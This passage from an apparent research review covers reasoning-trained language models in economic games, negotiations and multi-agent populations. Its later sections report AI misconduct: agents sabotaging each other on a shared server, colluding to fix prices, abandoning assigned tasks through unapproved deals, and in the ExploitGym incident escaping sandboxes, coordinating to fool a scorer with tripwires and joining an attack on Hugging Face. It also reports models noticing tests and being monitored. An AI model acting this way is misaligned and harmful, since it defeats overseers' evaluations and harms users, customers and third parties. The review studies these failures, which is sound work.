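Shapira and colleagues argue that post-trained models predict that people will behave as textbooks recommend. Those predictions work for an isolated choice, but people in repeated games retaliate and hold grudges. If they are right, a researcher who tests a model only on one-shot games will overestimate how well it simulates people in longer games. The study covers post-training in general, so it can't show whether reasoning training adds to the problem.

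### A task where thinking makes models look more human

The main contrary finding comes from *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026), first titled *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition*. In the study's game, the player sees four buttons. One flashes red 90 per cent of the time, and the others half the time. After 2 to 15 presses, the player must say which button is biased. Forty-six people each completed 100 games.

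Guiomar and colleagues distinguished between losing because a player pressed uninformative buttons and losing because the player drew the wrong conclusion from good evidence. They measured the first as the gap between the best possible success rate, 67.8 per cent, and the rate a perfect reasoner would achieve with the player's own evidence. They measured the second as the gap between the perfect reasoner's rate and the player's actual success rate.

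| Players | Lost through poor choice of evidence (percentage points) | Lost through poor conclusions (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 | 5.8 |
| Models with extended reasoning | 5.1 | 2.9 |

Extended reasoning cut the models' losses from poor conclusions by 10.9 points and their losses from poor evidence by only 3.0. Guiomar and colleagues also fitted a decision-making model to every player, with settings for memory, decisiveness and the tendency to repeat a choice. Extended reasoning generally moved the language models' settings towards the human ones.

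But people succeed at this task about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, so nearly anything that improves a weak model will also bring its success rate closer to theirs. In the table, reasoning models appear to reach a similar success rate while making different mistakes. People chose their evidence almost perfectly and then misjudged it, while the models did the reverse. A simulation built from these models would get the average score about right but the reasons for failure wrong. The task also has only one player, so it can't test how anyone responds to other people.

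### Five agents and a deadline

Andric's experiment does involve interaction. It imitates negotiated rulemaking, a US practice in which an agency asks the affected parties to agree on a rule before it adopts one. Two of the three scenarios concern limits on banks' trading, and the third concerns who loses electricity first in an emergency. Five agents, one of them playing the regulator, each have a private list of aims and of demands they must reject. They share fifteen turns, and then the regulator decides whatever is still open.

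On each turn, one agent chooses to support, oppose, concede, counter or exit, and adds a short explanation. A fixed rule then classifies the ending from the last ten moves. The run counts as a compromise if at least 30 per cent of those moves are concessions, made by two or more agents. It counts as a consensus if at least 80 per cent of them are support or concessions, and so is every move in the final round. Nearly every other run counts as a failure to agree.

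Some agents had no notes, others ran in thinking mode without notes, and a third set kept short private notes that they rewrote every turn. The notes had five headings: the agent's own concessions, other parties' concessions, the state of the talks, the agent's view of its opponents, and the open issues. Each figure below is the number of runs out of 45 that ended in agreement.

| Model | No notes | No notes, thinking on | Own notes |
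|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0 | 0 | 43 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | 0 | 41 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 | – | 32 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 25 |

Without notes, 314 of 315 runs ended with no agreement, including all 135 in thinking mode. Thinking did change how the failures looked. GPT-5.2 with thinking countered on every turn, while DeepSeek V3.2 with thinking seemed to bargain in earnest. In DeepSeek's electricity runs, at least one agent softened its position in 14 of 15, and no two runs followed the same sequence of moves. But when Andric read the closing turns, he found that a party was still rejecting a core demand in every run, most often the utilities' demand to recover their costs. A researcher who checked only for varied behavior would have missed this and approved the model.

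When Andric reran DeepSeek's thinking mode with more room for output, 2 of 45 runs reached agreement, up from zero. The design can't show whether thinking makes agents less willing to compromise, because agents without it already failed to agree almost every time.

The notes helped only when the agents wrote them. When Andric gave Gemini a ready-made summary of who had softened and how many turns were left, it countered on all 225 turns. This is a weaker test than it sounds, because a summary of concessions contains little when nobody concedes. Free-form private notes and notebooks with other headings also produced no agreements. The five headings still worked when reworded without the vocabulary of concession, so the effect doesn't depend on that vocabulary prompting agents to give way. DeepSeek with both notes and thinking agreed in 12 of 15 runs, so thinking did not cancel the benefit.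 But agents with notes are not realistic negotiators either, since Gemini's compromised almost every time and Andric knows of no human setting where that happens.

### Were the agents right to hold out?

Refusing to agree may have been sensible, since under the prompt the authority will settle open issues "based on positions taken" and there is no penalty for waiting. A party that expects the authority to split the difference would weaken its own case by conceding first. Economists who study labour disputes call this the chilling effect of arbitration.

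Andric offers three replies. First, simple scripted agents that conceded more readily as the deadline approached reached agreement in 14 of 15 runs under the same rules, though agents scripted to wait for someone else to concede, or to always counter, never did. Second, agents that had decided to hold out should have produced flat transcripts, and DeepSeek's were not flat. Third, the language models reached agreement under the same deadline once they kept notes.

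The first and third replies show that agreement was possible, but not that it was wise, since the game assigns no payoffs and the scripts conceded only because Andric had programmed them to. The second reply works for DeepSeek but not for GPT-5.2, whose transcripts were as flat as a deliberate refusal would be.

A stronger answer is that a sampler should be judged by how closely it matches people's behavior, not by whether it acts rationally. Even if holding out is the best move, not everyone does it. Real negotiated rulemaking reaches full consensus in roughly a third of cases. If the agents reached consensus at the same rate, the chance of fifteen failures in a row would be about 1 in 440. However, real negotiators meet over months, while each of these agents had only three turns. Nobody has run the same exercise with people, so human groups might also fail nearly every time. The experiment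 is therefore good evidence that thinking mode doesn't produce agreement here, but weaker evidence that the agents are unlike people.

### Twelve models against published human results

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) directly compares models with people using a benchmark called SILICA. Its five parts are a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a set of bargaining games, a number-guessing game and a game in which agents must agree on a shared name. The human results for each part come from published experiments. Bin Tareaf tested twelve open-weight models, all small enough to run on one consumer graphics card.

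In the public goods game, the models resembled people mainly in the first round, when eight of eleven contributed close to the human average of half their money. People's contributions then fall to about 15 per cent, but seven of the models gave more as the game went on and only one gave less. A simple script that matches what others contribute reproduced the human decline. In the prisoner's dilemma, no model's cooperation rate fell within the human range of 20 to 50 per cent.

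The result about reasoning comes from the ultimatum game, played for 100 points. People tend to refuse offers below about a third of the total, and a model could imitate that from its training text without considering the payoffs. Bin Tareaf therefore changed the game so that refusing gave the responder 40 points. A responder who wants the most points should now refuse any offer under 40 and accept any offer over 40.

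Only offers between about 30 and 40 can separate a remembered threshold from a calculated one, and most models never met such an offer, because a copy of the same model was making the offers. So Bin Tareaf also gave every responder the same fixed schedule, from 10 to 50 points, with twenty games at each of nine offers. In the altered game:

- R1-Distill, a small model trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1, refused offers of 10 to 37 in more than 95 per cent of games and accepted offers of 40 and above.
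- Qwen3-32B refused offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which is roughly the human threshold and cost it points.
- Qwen3-8B accepted everything, including 10 points when refusing would have earned it 40.

R1-Distill was the only reasoning-trained model of the twelve and the only one to set its threshold where the payoffs required, as the incentive-following view predicts. But it was not more human overall. It offered an average of 20 points when people offer 40, which tied for the largest error of any model. Its cooperation rate of 73 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma was above the human range, though closer to it than the rates of nine other models. Bin Tareaf concludes that reasoning training makes a model more responsive to its situation without making it more like a person. The two qualities are compatible, though, because people would presumably also refuse more offers if refusing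 paid 40 points, and a good sampler would have to reflect that. There are no human results for the altered game to test this.

The finding rests on one model, R1-Distill, which completed 11 runs of the basic prisoner's dilemma, compared with 30 for the other models, and too few public goods games to report. R1-Distill also learned by imitating a reasoning model's answers, so it isn't a direct test of reinforcement learning. Bin Tareaf labels the reasoning result exploratory. The study could have compared the Qwen3 models with thinking on and off, but kept thinking off throughout.

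A step-by-step prompt did lower the cooperation of one of them, Qwen3-8B, by 99 percentage points in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, from every round to almost none. The model went from cooperating far more than people do to cooperating far less, as Qwen3-30B did with thinking on in Li and Shirado's one-round version. Listing the two actions in the opposite order lowered cooperation by 58 points in another model, Qwen3-14B, so a simulated society's behavior can depend as much on the layout of a prompt as on how its members reason.

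## What happens to groups and populations that contain reasoning models

Most of the experiments described so far measure one model's choices. o1 cooperates less than GPT-4o in a short game, but we can't predict from this how a population containing both will behave, because the difference can shrink, persist or spread. A habit can spread only if the agents that have it keep meeting others and something makes it more common. Other agents may adjust to it, users may copy it because it benefits them, or companies may replace agents that lack it. Even then, rules that remove the benefit can stop it.

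### GPT-4o and o1 in the same group

Li and Shirado tested the effect of repeated interaction in their third experiment. They formed groups of four from GPT-4o and o1, in all five possible mixes, and ran each mix 100 times. Each group played ten rounds of the public goods game, and each player received a new 100 points every round. After each round, the players were told the others' choices and everyone's earnings. The opening prompt again left it uncertain whether there would be future rounds.

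All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, and all-o1 groups earned 740. The total fell with each o1 that replaced a GPT-4o. Over ten rounds, cooperation stayed very high in the all-GPT-4o groups and at around 20 per cent in the all-o1 groups.

In the mixed groups, the two models became more alike. GPT-4o cooperated less as the rounds went on, and its decline was steeper in groups with more o1 agents. o1 cooperated somewhat more when it played with GPT-4o. In groups with two of each, cooperation started at 57.5 per cent and ended below 50, so GPT-4o's decline outweighed o1's increase.

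o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners, at least in the early rounds. That advantage depended on the difference in their behaviour. Everyone in a group receives the same share of the pot, so two players' earnings in a round differ only by the difference in what they put in. Once GPT-4o contributes as rarely as o1 does, o1 earns no more than GPT-4o. By giving less, GPT-4o protected itself from exploitation, but it also made the whole group poorer.

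### Winning inside a poorer group

A simplified version of the game shows how o1 can earn more than GPT-4o in every mixed group while making groups poorer. Each player starts a round with 1 unit, and contributions double as before. High contributors give 95 per cent of the time and low contributors 20 per cent, close to the one-round rates for GPT-4o and o1. Unlike the real models, these players never adjust to one another.

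In an all-high group, the four rates add up to 3.8. On average, each player keeps 0.05 and receives half of 3.8, or 1.90, from the pot, for total earnings of 1.95. In an all-low group, each player keeps 0.80 and receives 0.40, for total earnings of 1.20. The table also includes the mixed groups.

| High contributors in the group | Each high contributor earns | Each low contributor earns | Group average |
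|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.95 | – | 1.95 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 2.33 | 1.76 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.95 | 1.58 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 1.58 | 1.39 |
| 0 | – | 1.20 | 1.20 |

In every mixed group, low contributors earn 0.75 more than high contributors. But when a player switches from high to low, that player gains 0.375 and the other three each lose 0.375, so the group's total earnings fall by 0.75. If all four switch, each earns 1.20 instead of 1.95.

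In the evenly split group, low contributors earn 1.95, the same as everyone earns in the all-high group. With a third low contributor, even the low contributors earn less than 1.95. An o1 agent benefits from being in a group with GPT-4o agents, especially when it is the only o1.

The calculation gives all-high groups about 1.6 times the earnings of all-low groups, but Li and Shirado's totals differ by a factor of 5.3, mostly because they leave out the groups' starting points. A group that kept everything for ten rounds would still have its 4,000 starting points, so a total of 740 can't include them. The published figures make sense only as gains on top of those points, and a group can gain at most 4,000. Adding the starting points back gives 7,932 and 4,740, or about 198 and 119 points per player per round, close to the 195 and 120 calculated from the fixed rates. In groups made up of a single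 model, the models therefore behaved much as the calculation predicts. Replacing GPT-4o with o1 reduced total earnings by about 40 per cent, rather than the 81 per cent that the published totals suggest.

The size of the loss also depends on the pair of models. Li and Shirado tested only GPT-4o and o1 in groups. If the models' one-round rates held, turning on thinking for a whole group would lower each player's earnings from 1.99 to 1.93 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 1.64 to 1.00 with Qwen3-30B.

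### When users copy success

The mix of models in each of these groups was fixed, so o1's higher earnings could not lead to more o1 agents. In practice they might, because a user whose assistant does badly can switch to a setup that works better for someone else. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated this switching in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They suggest it could matter when, for example, many assistants share a rate-limited online service. Each assistant can help its own user by sending more requests, but if too many do, the service slows down for everyone.

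Asking a model for every decision in a population of hundreds would be expensive. Willis and colleagues therefore had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each write strategies in plain language and then turn them into computer code. Half of the prompts asked for a Collective strategy, using words such as "altruistic", and half asked for a Selfish one, using words such as "opportunistic". This produced 9,216 strategies for three games, each lasting twenty rounds:

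- a public goods game in which contributions double;
- a collective-risk game in which everyone receives a benefit if at least half of the group contributes;
- a common-pool game in which players harvest a stock that regrows, unless they take too much.

A strategy can respond to how many other players cooperated in the previous round but not to which ones did. One typical Selfish strategy from GPT-5.4 Mini starts by defecting and cooperates only after at least half of the others have done so for two rounds in a row. If everyone in a group uses it, nobody ever cooperates, because each player waits for the others to begin.

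Willis and colleagues first mixed each model's own Collective and Selfish strategies in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256. In the public goods game, the earnings of Claude and GPT groups collapsed once the share of Collective strategies fell to around 40 per cent. Gemini groups did fairly well even when every strategy was Selfish, because Gemini's Selfish strategies cooperated more readily at the start. But in the common-pool game with 64 players, Gemini groups reached only half the possible welfare even when every strategy was Collective.

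The researchers then simulated 512 users, each with one of the three models and one of the two kinds of prompt. In each generation, users played four games in random groups, all of 4 players or all of 64. Each user then compared scores with one other user, chosen at random, and copied that user's model and type of prompt with probability

*P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(πⱼ − πᵢ)))*

where *πᵢ* is the user's own score on a scale from 0 to 1, *πⱼ* is the other user's score, and *β* sets how much the difference matters. With *β* at 1, as in the main runs, a user who scored 0.3 copies one who scored 0.5 about 55 per cent of the time. Copying in the other direction happens 45 per cent of the time. That is a weak preference for success, but it accumulates. A setup that always kept this lead would grow from 1 per cent of users to half of them in roughly 50 generations, and the simulation ran for 2,000. Small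 random changes kept any setup from disappearing for good.

The table shows the average state of the population at the end. Welfare runs from 0, the lowest total a group could earn, to 100, the highest.

| Game | Groups of 4: Collective users, % | Groups of 4: welfare | Groups of 64: Collective users, % | Groups of 64: welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40 | 65 | 11 | 4 |
| Collective risk | 18 | 57 | 9 | 23 |
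| Common pool | 56 | 91 | 19 | 15 |

If scores had no influence on copying, about half of the users would have Collective prompts. The share was lower than that everywhere except in the common-pool game with small groups, which means selection favoured Selfish prompts. In groups of 64, Selfish users took over in all three games and welfare was poor.

Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups protect cooperation because they differ more from one another. When half of the users are Collective, one in sixteen groups of four will consist entirely of Collective users, and if such groups earn much more, others will copy their members. Groups of 64 nearly all contain a similar mix, so there are few cooperative groups to copy. But the incentives also change with group size. The pot doubles at any group size, so a contributor gets back half of each unit in a group of 4 but only about 3 per cent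 in a group of 64. In the other two games, one player's restraint also affects the outcome less in larger groups. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of these weaker incentives from the effect of having fewer cooperative groups.

The main result holds when the settings change. With sixteen games per generation instead of four, no figure in the table moved by more than two points. Making users more sensitive to scores generally left fewer Collective users, but this did not always lower welfare. With *β* at 4, the share of Collective users in small common-pool groups fell to 12 per cent while welfare rose to 94, because most users had switched to Gemini with a Selfish prompt, and those strategies maintained the stock well in groups of four.

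These results don't measure an effect of reasoning, because Willis and colleagues ran every model at low reasoning effort to save money and never varied it. The selfishness came from the prompts. The simulation shows that a population can become less cooperative through copying alone, even if no individual model changes. If more reasoning made strategies more selfish, copying could spread those strategies, but users would be selecting them for their earnings, not for the reasoning behind them.

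### Other populations, other outcomes

Selection doesn't always lower cooperation. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), as summarised in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), ran a giving game over ten generations. In each generation, the top half of the agents survived and advised the newcomers, who then wrote their own strategies. Cooperation rose among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those based on GPT-4o, and did not rise reliably among those based on Gemini 1.5. All three models are instruction-tuned, so differences in reasoning training don't explain why the same selection rule produced opposite trends.

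Some of the change may have come from how models rewrite strategies rather than from selection. If a model tends to make strategies a little kinder or harsher each time it rewrites them, cooperation will drift in that direction regardless of which agents survive. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge they can't rule this out. The simulated-market study measures this drift separately by adding a neutral condition in which success doesn't affect survival.

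In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a bias towards cooperation survived selection in populations of 12 agents playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The paper describes an apparent tension between this result and those for hundreds of agents. Differences between the games may explain part of it. In a two-player game, an agent can punish a partner who cheated it and keep cooperating with everyone else. In Willis's groups, an agent can punish a cheater only by no longer contributing, which also hurts the cooperators.

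The outcome also depends on whom agents can copy. Huynh and colleagues applied a similar copying rule to their collective-risk game, in which six players must together contribute 120 units or probably lose everything. When the whole population was a single group of six, selection favoured the model that contributed least, and groups reached the target less often. When agents came from a larger population and played in random groups, selection favoured a model that contributed exactly its fair share, if the risk of loss was moderate or high.

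For example, suppose that the risk of disaster is 90 per cent and that five players pay their fair share of 20 units while the sixth pays nothing. The group falls short, so each of the five expects to keep a tenth of their remaining 20 units, or 2, and the sixth expects to keep a tenth of 40, or 4. Paying nothing looks like the better strategy within that group, but players in a group where everyone paid keep 20 each. Users who can see only their own group will copy the player who paid nothing, while those who can see other groups can tell that they would keep more if everyone paid.

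A larger population helped cooperation in Huynh's study, while larger groups hurt it in Willis's. Population size is the number of agents available to copy, and group size is the number sharing a pot. The two can differ widely, since an operator could have thousands of agents working in groups of four.

Groups of fair-share players were also fragile. They often missed the target when a single partner stopped contributing in the last round, because they had paid no more than was needed. Groups that had overpaid could still reach it. A model that wastes money when playing with copies of itself may therefore be the safer partner in a mixed group.

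### Whose habits a mixed group adopts

Agents can also adopt a habit that brings them no reward. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Who Is the Influencer?* using a *naming game*, in which a population settles on a shared label for something. The labels were meaningless strings such as "fmhja", so none was correct, and the prompt didn't mention a reward or a goal of agreement.

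A typical population had 24 agents, eight each from a large, a medium and a small model in the same family. Each agent's memory held 20 labels and started filled with its own model's label. In each interaction, one randomly chosen agent produced a label, and another added it to its memory and dropped the oldest entry. This continued until the population agreed or had completed 1,440 interactions.

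In all seven model families, the population settled most often on the strongest model's label, followed by the medium model's and then the small model's. With only two models, the stronger model's label won 67 per cent of the time in the GPT-5 family and 81 per cent in the Claude family, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. When three models of similar size from different families played one another, their labels won 39, 36 and 25 per cent of the time, which is not clearly different from an even split.

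Minegishi and colleagues attribute this to how consistently each model follows its own memory. If 60 per cent of an agent's memory is one label, an agent that reflects its memory exactly will produce that label 60 per cent of the time. By their estimates, the smallest Gemma 4 model would produce it 72 per cent of the time and the largest 77 per cent. The larger model therefore keeps repeating its own label for longer while other labels enter its memory, and the smaller models' memories gradually fill with that label. The researchers suggest that larger models follow their memory more consistently because they are better at picking up patterns from their prompts. They estimated this consistency from the same runs it is meant to explain, so the fit is not an independent test.

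This result does not show that reasoning models lead groups, even though the strongest models now usually reason. The largest model also won in the GPT-4.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, which have no trained reasoning. All three models in the GPT-5 family are reasoning-trained, so reasoning training can't explain why one beat the others. The study also did not compare thinking settings. A direct test would give one label to copies of a model with thinking on and another to copies with thinking off.

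The outcome of such a test is hard to predict. Reasoning might help an agent count the labels in its memory and follow the majority more consistently, or it might lead the agent to decide that the choice is arbitrary. Reasoning sometimes helps models resist a wrong majority, but mostly by letting them check the answer, which they can't do when the label is meaningless.

We also can't infer from the result whether a strong model could spread cooperation or free riding, because adopting another agent's label doesn't require giving up points, as contributing to a pot does. In Li and Shirado's evenly split groups, neither model adopted the other's behaviour.

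### Rules that change what spreads

The groups Li and Shirado studied could not punish free riders, exclude them or make binding agreements. Willis and colleagues also left out such institutions, and conclude that large populations of agents need them. *CoopEval* tests four institutions (repeated play, reputation, mediators and contracts) on recent models that nearly always defect without them.

A contract can turn the prisoner's dilemma into a game in which cooperating always earns more than defecting. In the benchmark's version, two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1 each. A lone defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets nothing. If both players sign a contract that makes a lone defector give the cooperator 2 points, cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 1, whatever the other player does.

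A mediator plays on behalf of anyone who delegates their decision to it. Players know in advance that it will cooperate if both delegate and defect if only one does. A player who delegates can't be exploited and never does worse than by defecting, so even a selfish player has a reason to delegate.

Contracts and mediators produced the most cooperation among the capable models. Repeated play was much less effective when partners kept changing. In the benchmark's simulation, where models that earn more become more common, selection increased cooperation under these four institutions. In Willis's large groups, copying successful members had spread selfish strategies, so whether selection favors cooperation depends on what the rules reward. If reasoning helps models follow incentives, as the gossip experiments suggest, a population of reasoning models could benefit more than others from good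 rules and suffer more from their absence. None of these population studies tested this by varying only the amount of reasoning.

Letting agents talk may also help. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) describes populations of neutral, deceptive and benevolent agents playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each type grows in number when it earns more than average. Without communication, an all-deceptive population was stable in 26 per cent of draws, meaning that small numbers of other agents could not displace it. With communication, the deceptive agents died out, and a benevolent population was stable in 70 per cent of draws. The agents were assigned their types, so this result too is about selection rather than reasoning.

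When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues let o1-mini choose between a group with sanctions and one without, it mostly chose the one without. Penalties and contracts work only on agents that are subject to them, so an operator who relies on them to keep agents like o1-mini cooperating would need to make them compulsory or make leaving less rewarding than staying.

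## How current reasoning models treat other agents in practical tasks

A player in a public goods game can only give or keep, and knows from the rules what each choice pays. Agents at work have many more options, such as ignoring a colleague, locking it out of a server or asking a person what to do, and they usually aren't told what each option is worth. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were among the most cooperative models in the games. Opus had the highest cooperation rate of Affonso's 25 models, and Sonnet cooperated with every generous partner in the last round of de Melo's experiment. But when Anthropic put copies of either model to work on the same server, the copies sabotaged one another.

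### Three agents and one server

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which three copies of one Claude model had four hours per run to rewrite a program on a shared machine in a new programming language. Anthropic assigned each copy a different language and didn't tell it about the other copies, so at most one could finish the job as instructed.

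Copies of every model soon assumed the others' changes were deliberate interference. They disabled one another's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly killed competing processes, and disguised their own software as another agent's. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its program identify itself as a rival's so that the rival's scripts would not target it.

Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model. Most Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 episodes either ended with one agent locking the others out or never settled. With the newer Claude Mythos 5, 98 per cent of episodes ended in a truce, often with apologies and a request for a person to decide. But Mythos agents often locked the others out first and restored their access later, so some of these truces followed a successful attack.

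The conflict is closer to the game of *chicken* than to a prisoner's dilemma. In chicken, each player does best by standing firm while the other gives way, and both do worst if neither gives way. There is no dominant strategy, so being good at finding one doesn't help a model. The agents also had to work out for themselves that their instructions conflicted and that they weren't under attack. In de Melo's games, Sonnet 4.6 mostly copied an exploitative partner's last move. That policy works when the partner's moves are visible and deliberate, but an agent that follows it and mistakes an accident for an attack can start a cycle of retaliation that neither side intended. This may be why a model that cooperated in the games worked badly with other agents here, though Anthropic didn't test the explanation.

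Anthropic reports no comparison between thinking on and off in this test or any of the others, so its experiments show how reasoning models behave but not how reasoning affects their behavior. Opus 4.6 and Mythos 5 can both reason before they act, so the contrast between them fits the view that the model version matters a great deal.

### Working on the same code

Agents cooperate better when their work doesn't overlap. In another test, Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and the same prompt, which asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects and review one another's findings. A separate agent decided which findings were new and valid. The swarm of Claude Mythos Preview agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Independent agents, each assigned its own part of the code, found 21 using 6.5 million tokens.

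The swarm found about ten flaws per million tokens and the independent agents about three, but this comparison overstates the swarm's advantage. Roughly half of the flaws it found were outside the core directories to which the independent agents were confined. Without those, the swarm's rate falls to about five per million, and Anthropic calls the two methods comparable. The methods found only 12 flaws in common, so the swarm's main advantage was probably the freedom to choose where to search. Its agents also built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw.

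Building something together was harder. Anthropic had swarms of 10 to 80 agents spend twelve hours making a text-based fantasy game. It measured how many proposed changes the agents merged into the shared program, and how much they worked on files that other agents had also written. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes but merged few of them, because the changes conflicted and the agents abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but only because each agent mostly worked on its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and merged their work.

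None of the swarms produced a good game. Telling agents which teams to form, or making one agent the chief executive, made little difference. Judged only by the number of merged changes, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview would have seemed like good collaborators, though they were mostly avoiding collaboration. A cooperation rate can similarly hide why a model cooperates.

### How a habit becomes a group failure

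Copies of one model tend to make the same choice in the same situation, even when they have thousands of options. When 30 agents started work on an early version of the fantasy game at once, 18 of them created a branch (a separate working copy of the code) called "mvp-game-loop". The name would have caused no trouble if only one agent had chosen it.

The same uniformity did more damage when agents had to share a system with limited capacity. Anthropic asked them to manage queues of jobs and gave them no other way to coordinate. Each agent could get its own jobs in sooner by asking more often, so the agents wrote programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. This is the rate-limited service that Willis and colleagues imagined, except that the agents all arrived at the selfish strategy independently, without any user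 having to copy it from someone else.

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where the agents could talk, they also settled on one strategy and all defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their earnings. A mixed population might have included a few players who kept cooperating. Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, since they will have different histories and many will come from other developers, but still less than people do.

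Groups also failed when one agent knew something that the others didn't. In a *hidden profile* task, four agents choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all know favour the wrong option, while facts known only to individual agents favour the right one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents did so in about 85 per cent of 400 episodes, and groups of the other Claude models in 17 to 36 per cent, which is below the 50 per cent expected from choosing at random.

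Making agents listen to one another more would help in the hidden profile task, but it would hurt when some reports are false. In a companion test, an agent made decisions such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85 per cent, while that of the Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent. Hussain and Nielbo found the same trade-off between resisting wrong majorities and accepting right ones. Mythos 5 did well on both tasks, so a model can avoid the trade-off by better judging which reports to believe. It is unknown whether Mythos 5's thinking or its training made the difference.

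### Cooperation at someone else's expense

Economic games usually affect only the players, so more cooperation is better for everyone involved. Agents doing practical tasks act for users and deal with customers, and either group can lose money when the agents cooperate.

Price-fixing is the plainest case. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product, each with a wholesale price of 10 and the aim of maximising its own profit. Suppose there are three sellers, and 30 buyers each take one unit from whoever is cheapest. If all three charge 15, each sells ten units and earns 50. A seller that drops its price to 14 makes all 30 sales and earns 120 that round. If the others then cut their prices to 11 and it does the same, each earns 10 a round. Over ten rounds, the seller that undercut the others earns 210, compared with the 500 it would have earned if all three had kept charging 15.

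The sellers therefore face a repeated social dilemma in which charging 15 is the cooperative move. That price also costs the buyers 120 more per round than a price of 11 would. When Anthropic's agents had a private channel, they began to collude in the first round, with one writing that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. Without a direct channel, they used the public listings to match one another's prices to the penny. The incentive view predicts this behaviour from agents told to maximise profit in a repeated game. A researcher who scored only the sellers would record a high cooperation rate.

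Agents can also agree among themselves to abandon their users' instructions. In several of the server conflicts, Mythos 5 agents agreed to settle the matter by testing which language ran fastest. The agent assigned to Rust, a language known for speed, looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself not to "be seen as metric shopping". The losers conceded gracefully, which ended the conflict, but two of the three agents had dropped their assigned jobs under a deal that no person had approved.

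The problem also affects safety checks. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) notes that companies now commonly have one language model review the actions and reasoning of another. A reviewer that cooperated with the agent under review would be worse than no reviewer, because people would go on trusting it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* argues more generally that individually safe agents may be unsafe as a group. One of its examples is a hacking group that split an attack among several agents to get around their safeguards.

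### Agents that ended their own runs

The best evidence that reasoning models will give something up for one another comes from the largest known case of agents cooperating against their developer's wishes. In July 2026, OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a program and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. The agents worked in separate sandboxes but found a way to leave messages for one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of the evaluation group METR and a contractor from Redwood Research, examines what followed.

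The contractor, Greenblatt (2026), reports that one agent concluded it couldn't solve its task legitimately and set up a message board in a shared software cache. Within hours, more than 50 agents had posted there and worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, which let them cheat on any task. About 1,200 agents used the board in the week the investigation covers, and 700 joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Their most common reason for joining was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

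Agents wrongly believed that the scorer would fail any agent that had obviously cheated. To find out what it checked, they built "tripwires" that would send information to the board when an agent submitted its answer. Submitting ended an agent's run, so the group recruited "sacrificial" agents to do it. i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) describes one that questioned whether the experiment was worth its remaining time but agreed after other agents repeatedly encouraged it.

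Information on the board was a public good, since any agent could read it no matter who had paid for it. A purely selfish agent would have waited for another agent to pay. These agents wrote long chains of thought, and some still paid, so reasoning models are not uniformly selfish.

The agents' generosity is harder to judge. An agent that had already seen its flag by cheating considered itself "poisoned" and likely to fail, so it would have lost little by ending its run. The help went to other agents, most of them running the same unreleased OpenAI model, and its purpose was cheating. The incident doesn't show whether such a model would give up anything for a person or a competitor's model. It also wasn't an experiment, so nobody varied the agents' thinking or ran a comparison group without it.

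Or Rubin, a sociologist at Tel Aviv University, offered i24NEWS three possible explanations. The agents may have given in to pressure because training had made them agreeable, they may have imitated the many examples of self-sacrifice in human writing, or OpenAI may have trained them in groups and rewarded the group's success. If agreeableness is the cause, agents should sacrifice themselves more often the more they are asked, even when the experiment is pointless. If group rewards are the cause, sacrifice should depend on how much the group stands to gain, and the agents would again be following incentives, but for the group's score instead of their own. The one agent that i24NEWS describes hesitated and then yielded to repeated requests, which fits agreeableness slightly better, but the other agents may also have persuaded it that the information was valuable.

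### Models that suspect a test

The games' results may also be misleading if models behave better when they think they are being tested. A prompt with two lettered options and a table of payoffs looks like an experiment, and the newer models in de Melo's study named strategies from the research literature as they played. Work on a server looks more like a real job. Apollo Research (2026) uses the term *verbalised evaluation awareness* for when a model writes in its chain of thought that it seems to be in a test. The models it lists include Opus 4.6, which was very cooperative in Affonso's games but very destructive on the shared server.

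Before release, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that in 96 per cent of episodes of one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. Both findings describe models that were reasoning, with no comparison to the same models with thinking off.

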